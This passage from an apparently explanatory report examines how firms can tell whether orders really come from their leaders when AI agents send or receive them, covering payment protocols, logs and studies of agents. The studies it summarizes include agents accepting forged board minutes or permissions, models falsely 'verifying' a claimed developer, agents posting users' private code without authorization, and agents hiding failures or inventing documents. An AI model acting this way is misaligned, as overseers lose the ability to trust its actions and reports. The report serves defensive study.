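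A cart mandate mostly settles whether the buyer decided on the purchase, provided the buyer reads it. An intent mandate leaves more doubt, since the agent may meet every condition and still buy overpriced or unsuitable chairs. Google published sample code with the protocol, which lets developers try exchanging mandates but doesn't measure how often an agent's purchases match what buyers meant. The protocol covers only purchases, so it wouldn't help against a false dismissal or press statement.

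In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a system from their company, ChainIT, in which an agent can propose a payment but never holds the means to make it. Separate software checks the agent's current powers, sets aside the amount from its budget, and then issues a credential that works once, for that exact payment. If the payee is new, the account has changed or the sum is larger, a person with independent authority must approve the exact details using a biometric check, such as a fingerprint.

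The design checks authority at the moment of payment, so an agent whose powers the chief executive canceled that morning can't pay in the afternoon. It applies the same rules to people, which matters because a finance director can also rely on an outdated delegation. But the company's own executives wrote the paper, and it illustrates the design with a scenario instead of reporting results from use. The protection also depends on the payment system refusing anything that lacks the one-time credential. Each organization writes its own policies, so the software will enforce a limit even if somebody set it too high.

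| Design | What the person authorizes | State of testing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth | An app's access to an account, within listed permissions | Long in everyday use for ordinary apps | Broad permissions; weak on chains of agents; invisible to the person who receives the message |
| Agent Payments Protocol | A specific purchase, or conditions for a later one | Google has published sample code | Doesn't show that a purchase within the conditions is what the buyer meant; covers only purchases |
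| Provable Authority | An agent's purpose, payees, limits and period, with personal approval beyond them | A vendor's design with a worked scenario | Needs payment systems that enforce it; only as good as the organization's policies |

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) identifies a gap affecting any such design between evidence of who an agent is, evidence that a particular request was allowed, and evidence of what the agent then did. If a system approves one payment and software swaps in another before execution, the approval is genuine but the payment is wrong. In their prototype, an agent can prove that a request satisfies a policy without revealing private details. The prototype doesn't yet check the circumstances of the request, and the paper leaves the link between approval and execution as an open problem.

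Otsuka and colleagues add that no current technology can verify whether an agent's action matches what the person intended. A firm that adopts one of these designs therefore still needs callbacks for critical instructions.

### What ordinary logs can reveal

Most firms will have to investigate their first suspicious order without any of this. They can start with the mail provider's records. If the agent connected with a token, the records may show which app sent the message, so investigators can distinguish it from messages sent from the chief executive's phone. They can also check which apps have access to the chief executive's account to see which agents could have sent the order.

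The records are much less useful if the agent used the leader's password or operated his browser, because they then show an ordinary session on his own laptop. Investigators have to look for indirect signs, such as a message sent while he was on a flight without internet access, or twelve long replies sent in one minute.

Timing can shift the odds a good deal. Suppose the agent sends messages evenly around the clock, so that about 16.7 percent of them leave between 1 and 5 a.m., and the chief executive sends 2 percent of his own in those hours. If investigators start out thinking that either is equally likely to have sent a particular message, and it left at 3 a.m., the chance that the agent sent it is

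16.7 ÷ (16.7 + 2) ≈ 89 percent

The figures are invented. An agent that sends mail only during office hours would not leave this pattern. The leader might also have written the message in the evening and scheduled it to go out at night.

Some agents record their own reasoning, but investigators should treat an agent's stated reason for sending an order as weaker evidence than the record of what it sent. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

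No log can show that a chief executive wanted an order sent. If he clicked "send" on a draft that his AI assistant wrote, the log records his click, and if he told the assistant aloud to make a payment, the log may record only the assistant's action. Investigators have to ask him what he intended, and someone who regrets an order has a reason to blame the software.

Records also expire. A firm that deletes its login records after 30 days could not have investigated an event like the Philadelphia tip, which came to light after 81 days. Firms should keep the records of their leaders' accounts for at least a year, where privacy law allows.

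A firm can test in advance how well it can identify a message's sender from its logs. The chief executive sends one harmless message by hand, each agent with access to his account sends another, and someone who doesn't know which is which tries to tell them apart using only the records. If that person can't, the firm should move the agents to their own accounts before it needs to trace a real order.

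## When the instruction is received by an AI agent

Some firms now let agents carry out orders as well as send them. If an agent pays suppliers whenever it receives an emailed order in the chief executive's name, an impostor can get a payment made without deceiving the finance officer, who may learn of it only from the bank statement. The agent can also pass the order to other agents, which may treat it as approved because it came from inside the firm.

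An agent built on a language model receives the chief executive's orders, a supplier's invoice and a thief's email all as text. Unless other software identifies the sender, the agent has to infer who it is from names, labels and wording.

### Forged board papers at a vending machine

In late 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs let an AI agent run a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom and invited the journalists to look for its weaknesses. The agent, a version of Claude named Claudius, ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers on the chat app Slack. According to the Journal's account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, one journalist told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule and had to stop charging. He had made up the rule, but Claudius cut every price to zero.

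After a week, a newer model took over, and a second agent named Seymour Cash joined as chief executive to supervise Claudius. For a while Claudius refused to lower prices. Then the reporter Katherine Long gave it a PDF describing the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She also gave it forged board minutes suspending Seymour's "approval authorities" and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour, which accepted the news after some discussion, and everything became free again.

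Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) confirms that the Journal's reporters tested both versions and found ways to get free goods. It doesn't mention the board papers, so the source for those details is the Journal's report. Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals as its conversation history grew. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use.

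The minutes named people in the Slack channel as directors, so if Claudius had asked a "director" to confirm the minutes, it might only have reached another journalist who wanted free snacks. Seymour was little use as a second approver because both agents ran on the same model and, as Anthropic found, shared many blind spots. Anthropic had given Claudius no way to pay suppliers so that it had to involve a person in every purchase. But the agents could change prices without involving a person, which was all the journalists needed to get free snacks.

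### Models that set their own identity tests

Asking a model to check who is writing may make matters worse. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026), a user told each of five models that they were one of its developers, and all five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, and to judge the answers. The researchers prepared those answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge.

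Claude refused to set a test because it couldn't check the answers against anything. ChatGPT set one but concluded that it couldn't verify the user, since knowledge doesn't prove identity. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 graded the answers and declared the user "Verified." Llama 3.2, an older model, also accepted the user as its developer and then described details of its own computer that didn't match the machine it was running on.

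Abbas and Xu call this *conversational false authentication*: a model treats an identity as established without any supporting evidence from outside the conversation. The test resembles the personal question that exposed the impostor at Ferrari, but the executive there already knew the answer. The models had no record to check the answers against, so a well-informed stranger could pass.

According to Qwen's and Mistral's replies, the new status gave the user no extra access. Llama still refused to reveal passwords and similar secrets. The false verdict would become dangerous if other software saved "verified developer" in an agent's memory and a later step relied on it, but the researchers did not observe this. They report one outcome for each model, which shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

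Agents with real powers have made a similar mistake. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual computers. One researcher took the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent detected that the account's permanent ID was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no history to consult there and accepted the name. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and it let the researcher reassign administrative access.

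The Marco Rubio impostor also relied on a display name that anyone could choose. Software can compare permanent IDs more reliably than a busy person can, but it has to do so in every channel.

### How false authority spreads between agents

In the same study, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added invented holidays, with rules for how agents should behave on them. The agent followed the rules and tried to shut down other agents. It also removed people from the server because the researcher had added them to a list of banned members. When other agents asked about the constitution, it gave them the link and explained the document. A company policy page would carry the same risk if agents consulted it before acting and an outsider could edit it.

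Many systems use an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a task among other agents and decides whose work to use. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, built a benchmark called TrustFork to test how much this decision depends on the identities those agents display. Each of its 1,890 tasks gave an orchestrator four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal. Some tasks falsely labeled an outside model as a member of the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 combinations of model and software.

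The orchestrator obtained the harmful subagent's response in 25.9 percent of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6 percent when they were reversed. The effect on the system's final action was smaller. The harmful response determined that action in 18.1 percent of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3 percent with reversed labels. In the paper's examples, the mix of models changed along with the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

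Even when another subagent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrator acted on the harmful advice 72 percent of the time on average, and at least 48 percent of the time in every system.

Mao and colleagues also tried proving to one orchestrator that the labels were genuine. Its score for harm at the end of the task rose in all three software frameworks they tested, in one case from 17.6 to 24.1. The proof showed which model had given the advice but not whether the advice was sound, and the researchers think it made the harmful subagent more credible. Hiding the labels worked better, improving 20 of 24 measures, although final harm still rose slightly in two frameworks.

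### Forged permission and genuine orders taken too far

An impostor may claim permission for an action without claiming to be anyone in particular. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three models software repairs that required editing a test file, which their instructions forbade. In some runs, a message said that a human principal had cleared the model to edit the file. Nothing supported the claim, and the standing rule had not changed.

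With the forged permission, GPT-5.6 Sol edited the file in 2 of 18 runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 1 of 14 and Claude Fable 5.1 in none of 20. Without it, no model edited the file in 150 runs, even when the message reported that another agent had done so without being punished. The claim of authority seems to have mattered more than another agent's example. Both of Sol's edits came in the seven runs where it had unrestricted editing tools. Seven runs are too few to estimate a rate, since 2 out of 7 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 71 percent.

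Agents also exceed genuine instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 real cases. In one, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's sensitive code there from the user's account. Four models attempted every task in three software frameworks, at low and high reasoning effort. In 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs, the models did something the user hadn't authorized. Because the tasks were based on known failures, this rate is not a forecast for ordinary office work.

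The agents overstepped almost as often at high reasoning effort (19.1 percent) as at low effort (19.3 percent). In matched tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when someone had planted malicious text (17.6 percent). A filter that looks only for attacks would therefore miss many of these failures.

Agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 percent of the other runs. The agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference. When a payment order arrives by email, the agent also has to ask the real chief executive rather than reply to the email.

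### Deciding permission outside the model

A firm can't count on a model to refuse every false order, so ordinary software outside the model should decide what the agent may do. The agent can learn from a message what somebody wants, but the message's text should never authorize the action. For example, the agent can read an email and propose a payment, but before any money moves, the payment system checks for a valid credential and ignores any claim in the email about who approved it.

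*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which software allows an action only if enough different people with the power to approve it have signed for that exact action and their approvals haven't expired.

The researchers tested the design on 48 simulated tasks, some with invalid proofs of approval. On those, Llama 4 Maverick requested the forbidden action in 54.2 percent of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The software blocked every one of these requests. This result was guaranteed, because the researchers built the software to reject invalid proofs, but it means that a model that accepts a forged approval can do no more with it than a model that rejects it. In 257 cases, the researchers followed a refusal by giving the model an accurate record of the situation,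 and the model chose a safe next step every time.

Abbas and Xu propose the same separation for identity. The agent can read a record of who the user is, who vouched for that and when it expires, but nothing the user or the model writes can change the record.

An agent with a valid credential can still be tricked into misusing it. For example, an invoice might contain hidden text telling the agent to send the money to a different account. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) calls this a *confused deputy* problem, in which someone manipulates an agent into using its authority for another purpose. The paper requires every step in a chain of agents to trace back to a human grant, which a delegation credential can record. Tracing the grant wouldn't catch the altered invoice if the credential covered payments to any account, so the system should also send suppliers' payments only to the accounts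 already on file.

### Finding actions that need no person

These checks fail if there is a way around them. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding one. For each outcome that matters, the method looks for every group of people and programs that can together bring it about, counting only groups in which every member is needed. If any of these groups contains only programs, the outcome can happen without human approval.

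A firm could apply this to the invoice assistant, which is allowed to pay only suppliers on an approved list. The table shows who could get money to an unvetted supplier.

| Who can add a supplier to the list | Smallest group that can pay an unvetted supplier | Is a person needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the purchasing manager | Purchasing manager and invoice assistant | Yes |
| The purchasing manager or a records agent | Records agent and invoice assistant | No |
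| The invoice assistant itself | Invoice assistant | No |
| A records agent, with the manager's touch on a hardware key | Manager, records agent and invoice assistant | Yes |

A records agent that can add suppliers may look harmless because it can't pay anyone. The firm finds the gap only when it considers both agents together.

Chen and colleagues examined three coding agents in 13 configurations, using a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file or reading stored credentials. When OpenAI's Codex was set to ask for approval, 597 of the outcomes were possible, and 279 of those needed the user as well as the agent. With full access, all 599 were possible, and the agent needed no one else for any of them. The name of a setting can also mislead. The planning mode of another tool, OpenCode, sounds more restricted than its building mode, but both allowed the same 537 outcomes, and one participant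 could bring about any of them alone.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks. The helper agents that Codex started had the same permissions as the main agent, so each was one more participant that could act alone. A reviewing agent adds a check only if the action can't go ahead without it. Even then, the count may be too high, because the method treats reviewers as separate however similar or careless they are. Claudius and Seymour Cash would count as two participants, although the same forged minutes persuaded both. The count may also be too high if the firm has overlooked a route.

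### What strict checks cost and what they miss

Checking takes time. When Mao and colleagues made an orchestrator verify its subagents' work before acting, the average task in one framework took 341 seconds instead of 153, but most safety measures improved. In another framework, six of eight measures got worse, which the researchers attribute to how few safe responses reached the orchestrator. Models may also become too cautious. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, Claude acted on only 0.8 percent of genuine claims when the rules required two of three people to sign.

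Fixed rules also work better for specific orders than for vague ones. Software can check an amount and an account number against set limits, but it can't easily check "Sort out the Lyon contract before Friday." When the agent receives a vague order, the firm can let it gather documents and prepare drafts, and require a credential only when something would leave the firm or be hard to undo. A chief executive who writes from a borrowed phone then gets his draft at once, but has to approve the payment on his own device.

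An agent that has accepted a false instruction can do some kinds of harm without triggering a check. It can slant a summary, recommend the wrong supplier or tell the finance officer that the chief executive has approved a deal. Staff should treat an agent's report of an approval like any other unsigned message.

Valid signatures don't make a claim true either. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Llama, the only model that met their conditions for the experiment. False claims got through only when the attacker controlled at least as many signers as the rule required, and then they always did. The software would also accept the signatures of two honest directors who had both fallen for the same false story, as the two men at Fideuram did.

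## Checking that the leader made the decision

Suppose the order to pay €2 million has passed every check. The chief executive signed it on his own device, answered the finance officer's callback and told her that the idea was his. An AI may still have made the decision if his AI assistant found the supplier, ruled out its competitors and wrote the reasons he gave her. His sincerity doesn't settle the question, since Fideuram's deceived chairman would also have sincerely confirmed his order. The Quincecare duty wouldn't help either, because it concerns dishonest signatories. The firm has to find out how the chief executive came to want the payment.

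### When advice becomes a substitute

A leader who follows an AI's recommendation has still made the decision himself if he could have decided otherwise and had independent grounds for his choice. He could have decided otherwise only if he had a real alternative, enough time to consider it and the power to stop the order by saying no. Independent grounds include at least some facts or reasons that did not come from the AI.

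A chief executive who compares three suppliers, phones one of them and then accepts his assistant's recommendation has made a decision. If the assistant shows him only one supplier and tells him that the others withdrew, he is free to refuse, but he has no information that would give him a reason to. He might also know that the supplier is unreliable but have no chance to stop the order, because he is in a meeting and the system sends every order unless he objects within ten minutes.

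Harry Truman's role in the atomic bombings of Japan is harder to classify. He learned of the bomb project only after becoming president in April 1945. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the memo Truman read that month from General Leslie Groves, the project's director. It opened by presenting the bomb as a way to win the war sooner and save American lives, and stated that the target had always been Japan. Groves also drafted the July order to drop the bomb, which cited the approval of the secretary of war and the army chief of staff but not the president's.

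Some historians conclude that Truman inherited the decision to use the atomic bomb. He insisted in his memoir that the decision had been his, and Knight-Boyle points out that he could have prevented the bombings and chose not to. But much of what he knew came from people who already expected to use the bomb.

### What launch codes prove

In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked his teacher how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president." Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* reports that Hering had assumed there were checks to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim. The Air Force replied that the answer was beyond his "need to know" and removed him from the training. After two years of appeals he had to leave the service, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011).

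Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. He or a military aide carries a card of codes, known as the biscuit. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* explains that these codes prove the president's identity and don't launch weapons themselves. He gives the right code over a secure line and says which attack option he has chosen. Officers in the Pentagon's war room then send encrypted orders to the launch crews. The president's military advisers may counsel him, but they must then transmit and carry out his order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

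The right code is good evidence of an order's origin, although it proves only that the speaker has the card. Knight-Boyle recounts that the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's codes from a hospital trash can after the attempt on his life in 1981. Encryption protects the order's integrity. The president's sole authority mostly settles the question of mandate, though Hering also wanted to know whether an order would be lawful. The codes are no evidence about the decision itself, because a president who was drunk or had been misled by his advisers would read out the same codes.

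Slate describes reports that James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defense secretary, told commanders to check any "unusual orders" from Nixon with him before acting. This would have added a second person, but one with no legal power to stop the president, and only for orders that a commander found unusual.

The gap remains partly because a country under attack might have only minutes to respond, and because officials feared that crews who debated their orders would weaken the threat of retaliation. A company can nearly always wait a day before paying a new supplier, so it has time to ask Hering's question. It should also ask much earlier than he could. A finance officer is poorly placed to examine her chief executive, just as a missile officer can't examine the president. The board, or someone who reports to it, can question the chief executive before a critical order reaches her.

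### The autopen dispute

An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature. In 2025 Republicans alleged that Joe Biden's aides had used one during his presidency to sign pardons and orders that he had not decided on. Nobody blamed an AI, but the dispute depended on what evidence shows that a leader made a decision.

A signature matters little in law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), a Justice Department opinion, concludes that a president may have a subordinate affix his signature to a bill, but stresses that it is not suggesting he may delegate the decision to approve it. A pardon doesn't need a signature if there is proof that the president made the decision, according to a 2024 appeals court ruling summarized in Racket News' *Timeline*.

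Republicans on the House Oversight Committee argued that this proof was missing. Their October 2025 report described record-keeping so lax that it was difficult or impossible to trace who had made a given decision. The report treated every autopen action as void without evidence that Biden had taken it, according to PBS's *House Republicans unveil Biden autopen report but offer little new information*.

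Their best example was a group of pardons from January 19, 2025, Biden's last night in office, which included members of his family. According to the committee's report, quoted in The New York Sun's *Oversight Committee Calls on DOJ To Investigate Legitimacy of Biden Pardons*, the pardons apparently followed a meeting that nobody documented at the time. At 10:31 that night, an email from chief of staff Jeff Zients's account approved using the autopen. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that an aide, Rosa Po, wrote and sent it. A person close to Zients said he had spoken to her and authorized it. The email would have passed every sender check, but it didn't show that Zients had written it, let alone that Biden had decided on the pardons.

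Democrats replied that no witness could identify any executive order or pardon issued without Biden's knowledge or authorization. According to the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025), Zients testified that Biden had considered the pardons over "many, many meetings," and Biden told the New York Times that he had made all of the decisions. PBS noted that the Republican report gave no specific example of a policy enacted without his knowledge.

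The testimony is weaker than the Democrats' count of 14 witnesses suggests. Three of the 14 invoked their constitutional right not to answer, according to the House Oversight Committee's *The Biden Autopen Presidency*. Their silence isn't evidence for either side. The other 11 had worked for Biden and had reason to defend his presidency, just as his opponents had reason to attack it.

For the largest groups of prisoners, Biden approved the criteria for clemency but not each name, according to a New York Times report quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Revealed*. A leader who approves a rule has decided on the rule but may not know what it will do. Biden described the 2,490 people whose sentences he commuted on January 17 as nonviolent drug offenders. Bradley Weinsheimer, a senior Justice Department lawyer, called this "untrue, or at least misleading" and wrote that he had no idea whether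 the president knew of the violent records of some of them, Axios reports. Democrats answered that Donald Trump had pardoned more than 1,500 January 6 defendants as a group because reviewing each case would have been "very, very cumbersome."

The committee wanted evidence that Biden had made the decisions, but the law professor Brian Kalt says in *No, Donald Trump can't unilaterally revoke Biden 'autopen' pardons* (Jacobson, 2025) that if the government tried to undo a pardon in court, it would have to prove that Biden had not authorized it. Trump declared the autopen documents void in December 2025, which legal experts told Jacobson he had no power to do. In March 2026, *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* (CBS News) reported that prosecutors had dropped a criminal inquiry because they could find no legal basis for a case. *DOJ signals it's still digging into Biden autopen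 use* (Oliver, 2026) cites other sources who said the inquiry was continuing.

A firm can use both standards at different times. If staff have no evidence that the leader decided on a critical order, they have good reason to wait before carrying it out. Once a supplier has relied on a signed contract, anyone who wants to cancel it should have to show that the leader didn't make the decision.

Biden's staff secretary, Stef Feldman, asked of one document, "When did we get [Biden's] approval of this?" A firm can appoint someone to check for the leader's approval, with the power to withhold his signature. For each critical decision, the leader would tell that person directly what he had chosen and why, and the record would list the options and who was present. Before approving a rule, he should see a few of the cases it would cover, and the record should say that he approved the rule rather than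 each case. A statement he makes a year later is weaker evidence than a record made at the time, because by then he knows how the decision turned out.

### How readily people defer to machines

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is good evidence against it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

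Experience helped, but even the experts did far worse when the machine was wrong, though they had the scan in front of them. A chief executive often sees only a summary, so he may have less chance of noticing a mistake.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, approve 93 percent of its permission requests, according to the company's 2026 post on the tool's auto mode. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the requests may be harmless. It would be more useful to know how many of the harmful requests they approve.

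In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that people were giving up their own judgment. They found a severe risk of this in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some, users had the AI write sensitive personal messages and apparently sent them word for word. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations favorably, so a leader's satisfaction with his assistant doesn't show that he is still thinking for himself. But these were consumer conversations, and few are likely to have involved running a company.

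A firm's own rules can encourage managers to defer to an AI system. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests that a machine's output can gain authority through delegation and organizational rules. For example, if managers must explain themselves only when they reject the system's recommendation, accepting it is less work. The firm can remove this incentive by asking managers for a reason whether they accept or reject the recommendation.

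### Agents that hide their failures

A leader who wants to judge for himself still depends on what his assistant tells him. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents tell their users when a task has gone wrong. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as a broken file reader or a document that didn't exist. They counted an agent as deceptive if its final report suggested success when the record of its actions showed failure, whether or not it intended to deceive.

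When agents couldn't open the file they needed, they gave an answer without reporting the problem 62.5 percent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi-k2. In another task, agents couldn't open the requested file, but the same folder contained a readable file with a similar name. They used the substitute without saying so in 54 percent of cases.

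The most serious failures came when the researchers asked for a document that didn't exist online. In 45 percent of cases on average, the agent wrote a false version and saved it as if it had downloaded it. GPT-5 never did this and always said its file was synthetic. A chief executive who asked for a supplier's accounts could receive a convincing set that his assistant had invented.

The tasks were designed to fail, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary briefing is false. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more honest. But the study found that concealment was more common when a task demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. When the researchers dropped this requirement for three of the models, the share of failures that went unreported fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for one, and by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for the others.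 A briefing form should therefore always include a space for "I could not find this out."

Telling agents not to guess and to report problems also helped, but it only lowered the three models' rates of deception from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent. For a critical decision, somebody should compare the briefing with the log of what the agent opened and downloaded.

### Asking for reasons without a device

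A simple test is to ask the leader to explain a recent decision in person, with no phone, computer or earpiece. Someone who reports to the board picks a few critical decisions at random and asks these questions:

1. What did you decide, and what was the best option you rejected?
2. Which fact mattered most, and how do you know it is true?
3. What would have changed your mind?

The chief executive who approved the €2 million order might say that he rejected a cheaper supplier because the warehouse manager told him it had missed two deliveries. The questioner can then check this with the manager. If the executive can say only that the chosen supplier "scored highest," he may have approved a choice that he didn't make.

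The leader could pass the questioning by memorizing the reasons in his AI briefing. This is harder if the questioner asks something unexpected, such as whether he would still have chosen the supplier if it had cost 20 percent more. How fluently he answers matters less than whether any of his reasons came from outside the briefing. A leader who did make the decision could also fail, since busy people forget even sound decisions. The questioner should therefore ask within a few days and treat one poor answer as a reason to look at the decision again.

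### Facts and briefings from elsewhere

A leader may explain his reasons clearly and still be wrong about the facts. For each critical decision, he can pick the two or three claims that would reverse it if they were false, and have a person check them at their source. If the assistant reports that the current supplier is about to go bankrupt, someone can call the supplier and read its published accounts. Asking a second AI system isn't an independent check if both systems read the same database.

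This catches false statements better than omissions, because nobody thinks to check an option that the briefing left out. To find omissions, the firm can have people prepare some briefings without AI. Suppose it makes 50 critical decisions a year, and its assistant has slanted 10 of the briefings. If the firm picks five decisions at random for a second, human briefing, the chance that at least one of them is slanted is

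1 − (40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46) ≈ 69 percent

At two days per briefing, this would take ten working days a year. The firm should choose the five only after the assistant has finished its work, so that the assistant can't take more care with those five. The human team should start from the original question, because an AI draft would influence what the team looks for.

The two briefings will differ even if the AI is honest, as two people's briefings would. The firm can learn how much difference to expect by occasionally having two human teams brief the leader on the same decision. The firm should worry if the AI's omissions keep favoring the same supplier or executive. The exercise also keeps staff able to brief the leader without the assistant, in case the firm ever has to switch it off.

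### Planting known errors

The firm can measure how carefully a leader reads. Over a quarter, an auditor plants one error in each of 20 proposals and counts how many the leader catches. The errors might be a total that doesn't add up, an expired quotation or a supplier owned by the manager who recommends it.

Suppose a leader normally catches 80 percent of such errors, each independently of the others. He should catch about 16 of the 20. The chance that he catches exactly *k* is

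C(20, *k*) × 0.8*ᵏ* × 0.2²⁰⁻*ᵏ*

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors out of 20. Adding this up for every *k* from 0 to 10 gives about 0.3 percent. If he catches 10 or fewer, bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and he has probably begun to read less carefully, or the errors were harder than usual.

The firm has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm. The table shows how often a leader would trigger one.

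| Alarm if he catches | Still catches 80% | Has slipped to 60% | Has slipped to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0.3% | 24% | 59% |
| 12 or fewer | 3% | 58% | 87% |
| 13 or fewer | 9% | 75% | 94% |

An attentive leader will almost never trigger an alarm at 10, but that alarm misses three in four leaders who have slipped to 60 percent. An alarm at 12 catches more of them, but if the firm tests ten leaders every quarter, it will produce about 1.3 false alarms a year when all of them are attentive. A second set of 20 errors can rule out most of these false alarms, since an attentive leader would fail both tests only about once in 1,000.

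These figures depend on the 80 percent catch rate, which the firm has to estimate. If a leader caught 16 of 20 errors in an earlier trial, his true rate could plausibly be from about 56 to 94 percent. At a true rate of 70 percent, he would catch 10 or fewer of 20 errors about 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent in the table. Several earlier trials, ideally with proposals that people wrote, would give a better estimate.

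The test is also easy to cheat. A leader who rejected every proposal would score 20 out of 20, so the auditor should also count the sound proposals he rejects. The leader might ask an AI assistant to find the mistakes, and then the score would measure the assistant's judgment instead of his. An AI that could read the auditor's list of planted errors could warn the leader about them and let its own errors through. The auditor should therefore keep the list on paper or on a system that no agent can reach.

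A planted error could do real damage if nobody removed it, so the auditor should correct each proposal as soon as the leader responds, before staff act on it. For payments, the auditor can also give the bank a list of orders to stop.

Even an honestly earned high score shows only that the leader catches errors he can find within the proposal, such as a total that doesn't match the numbers listed. He can't catch an invented fact that agrees with everything else on the page, so the firm still needs facts from a second source.

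A low test score is much more likely to come from overwork than from an AI taking over, since no such takeover is publicly known. The sensible response is to give the leader fewer decisions and longer deadlines, and to have him review the critical decisions he approved that quarter. The organization should not reprimand him, because leaders who expect a reprimand will find ways around the test.

### The objection that leaders have always relied on staff

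Chief executives may object that nobody tested them this way when people wrote their briefings. Human advisers also slant the facts, leave out options and tell leaders what they want to hear. Truman's briefing, for example, came from the man running the atomic bomb project.

Relying on others is normal, as the objection says, and a firm with one all-powerful chief of staff would benefit from the same tests. But human staff usually provide some checks without anyone planning them. They have different sources and rival ambitions, and some will object in writing, as Weinsheimer did. By contrast, one AI assistant might collect the facts, draft the options, summarize the objections and answer the leader's questions about all three. A single fault could then affect everything the leader sees.

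Leaders have also long tested human advisers by asking question after question. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, testified that the president questioned aides until they ran out of knowledge, to judge whether to trust their advice (House Oversight Committee Democrats). This works if the adviser eventually admits not knowing something. Many of the agents that Guo and colleagues tested made up an answer instead, so the leader needs to check some answers with a person who has seen the evidence.

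## Auditing instructions over time and recovering control

Callbacks and signatures verify one instruction at a time, and a firm saves its strictest checks for instructions that could do the most harm. An AI agent with access to a chief operating officer's account could avoid those checks by sending only routine orders. No single order would seem to need a callback, but 200 of them over a year could change who supplies the firm and who is able to object.

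Fraud by human insiders shows how long such abuse can last. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people enriching themselves at their employer's expense. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. The median was 8 months for ordinary employees and 23 months for owners and executives, perhaps because fewer people question someone senior. An AI agent using a leader's account would benefit from the same deference.

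### Comparing what leaders ordered with what staff did

In the basic audit, leaders each record the orders they give, staff record the orders they carry out, and an auditor who reports to the board compares the two lists.

The leader's list of orders he gave and the staff's list of orders they carried out have to come from separate sources. If the leader's AI assistant compiles his list from his sent mail, the list will include any false orders the assistant sent, and the two lists will match. The leader can instead keep his list in a notebook or on a device that never connects to the firm's network. The staff list should come from records of what the orders did, such as bank statements, signed contracts and personnel files.

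If the illustrative firm has ten leaders, its 20,000 instructions a year are about eight per leader per working day. Few people would keep writing down all eight for long, but leaders can record the critical and sensitive ones the same day. For routine orders, the auditor can show each leader a sample that includes a few instructions nobody gave, and ask which ones he gave. If he claims the false ones, the auditor can put little weight on his other answers.

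| Mismatch | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff carried out an order that the leader didn't record | An impostor or an AI agent gave it | He forgot to write it down, or a deputy gave it under a standing rule | Asks him about it in person and uses the agent logs to trace how it arrived |
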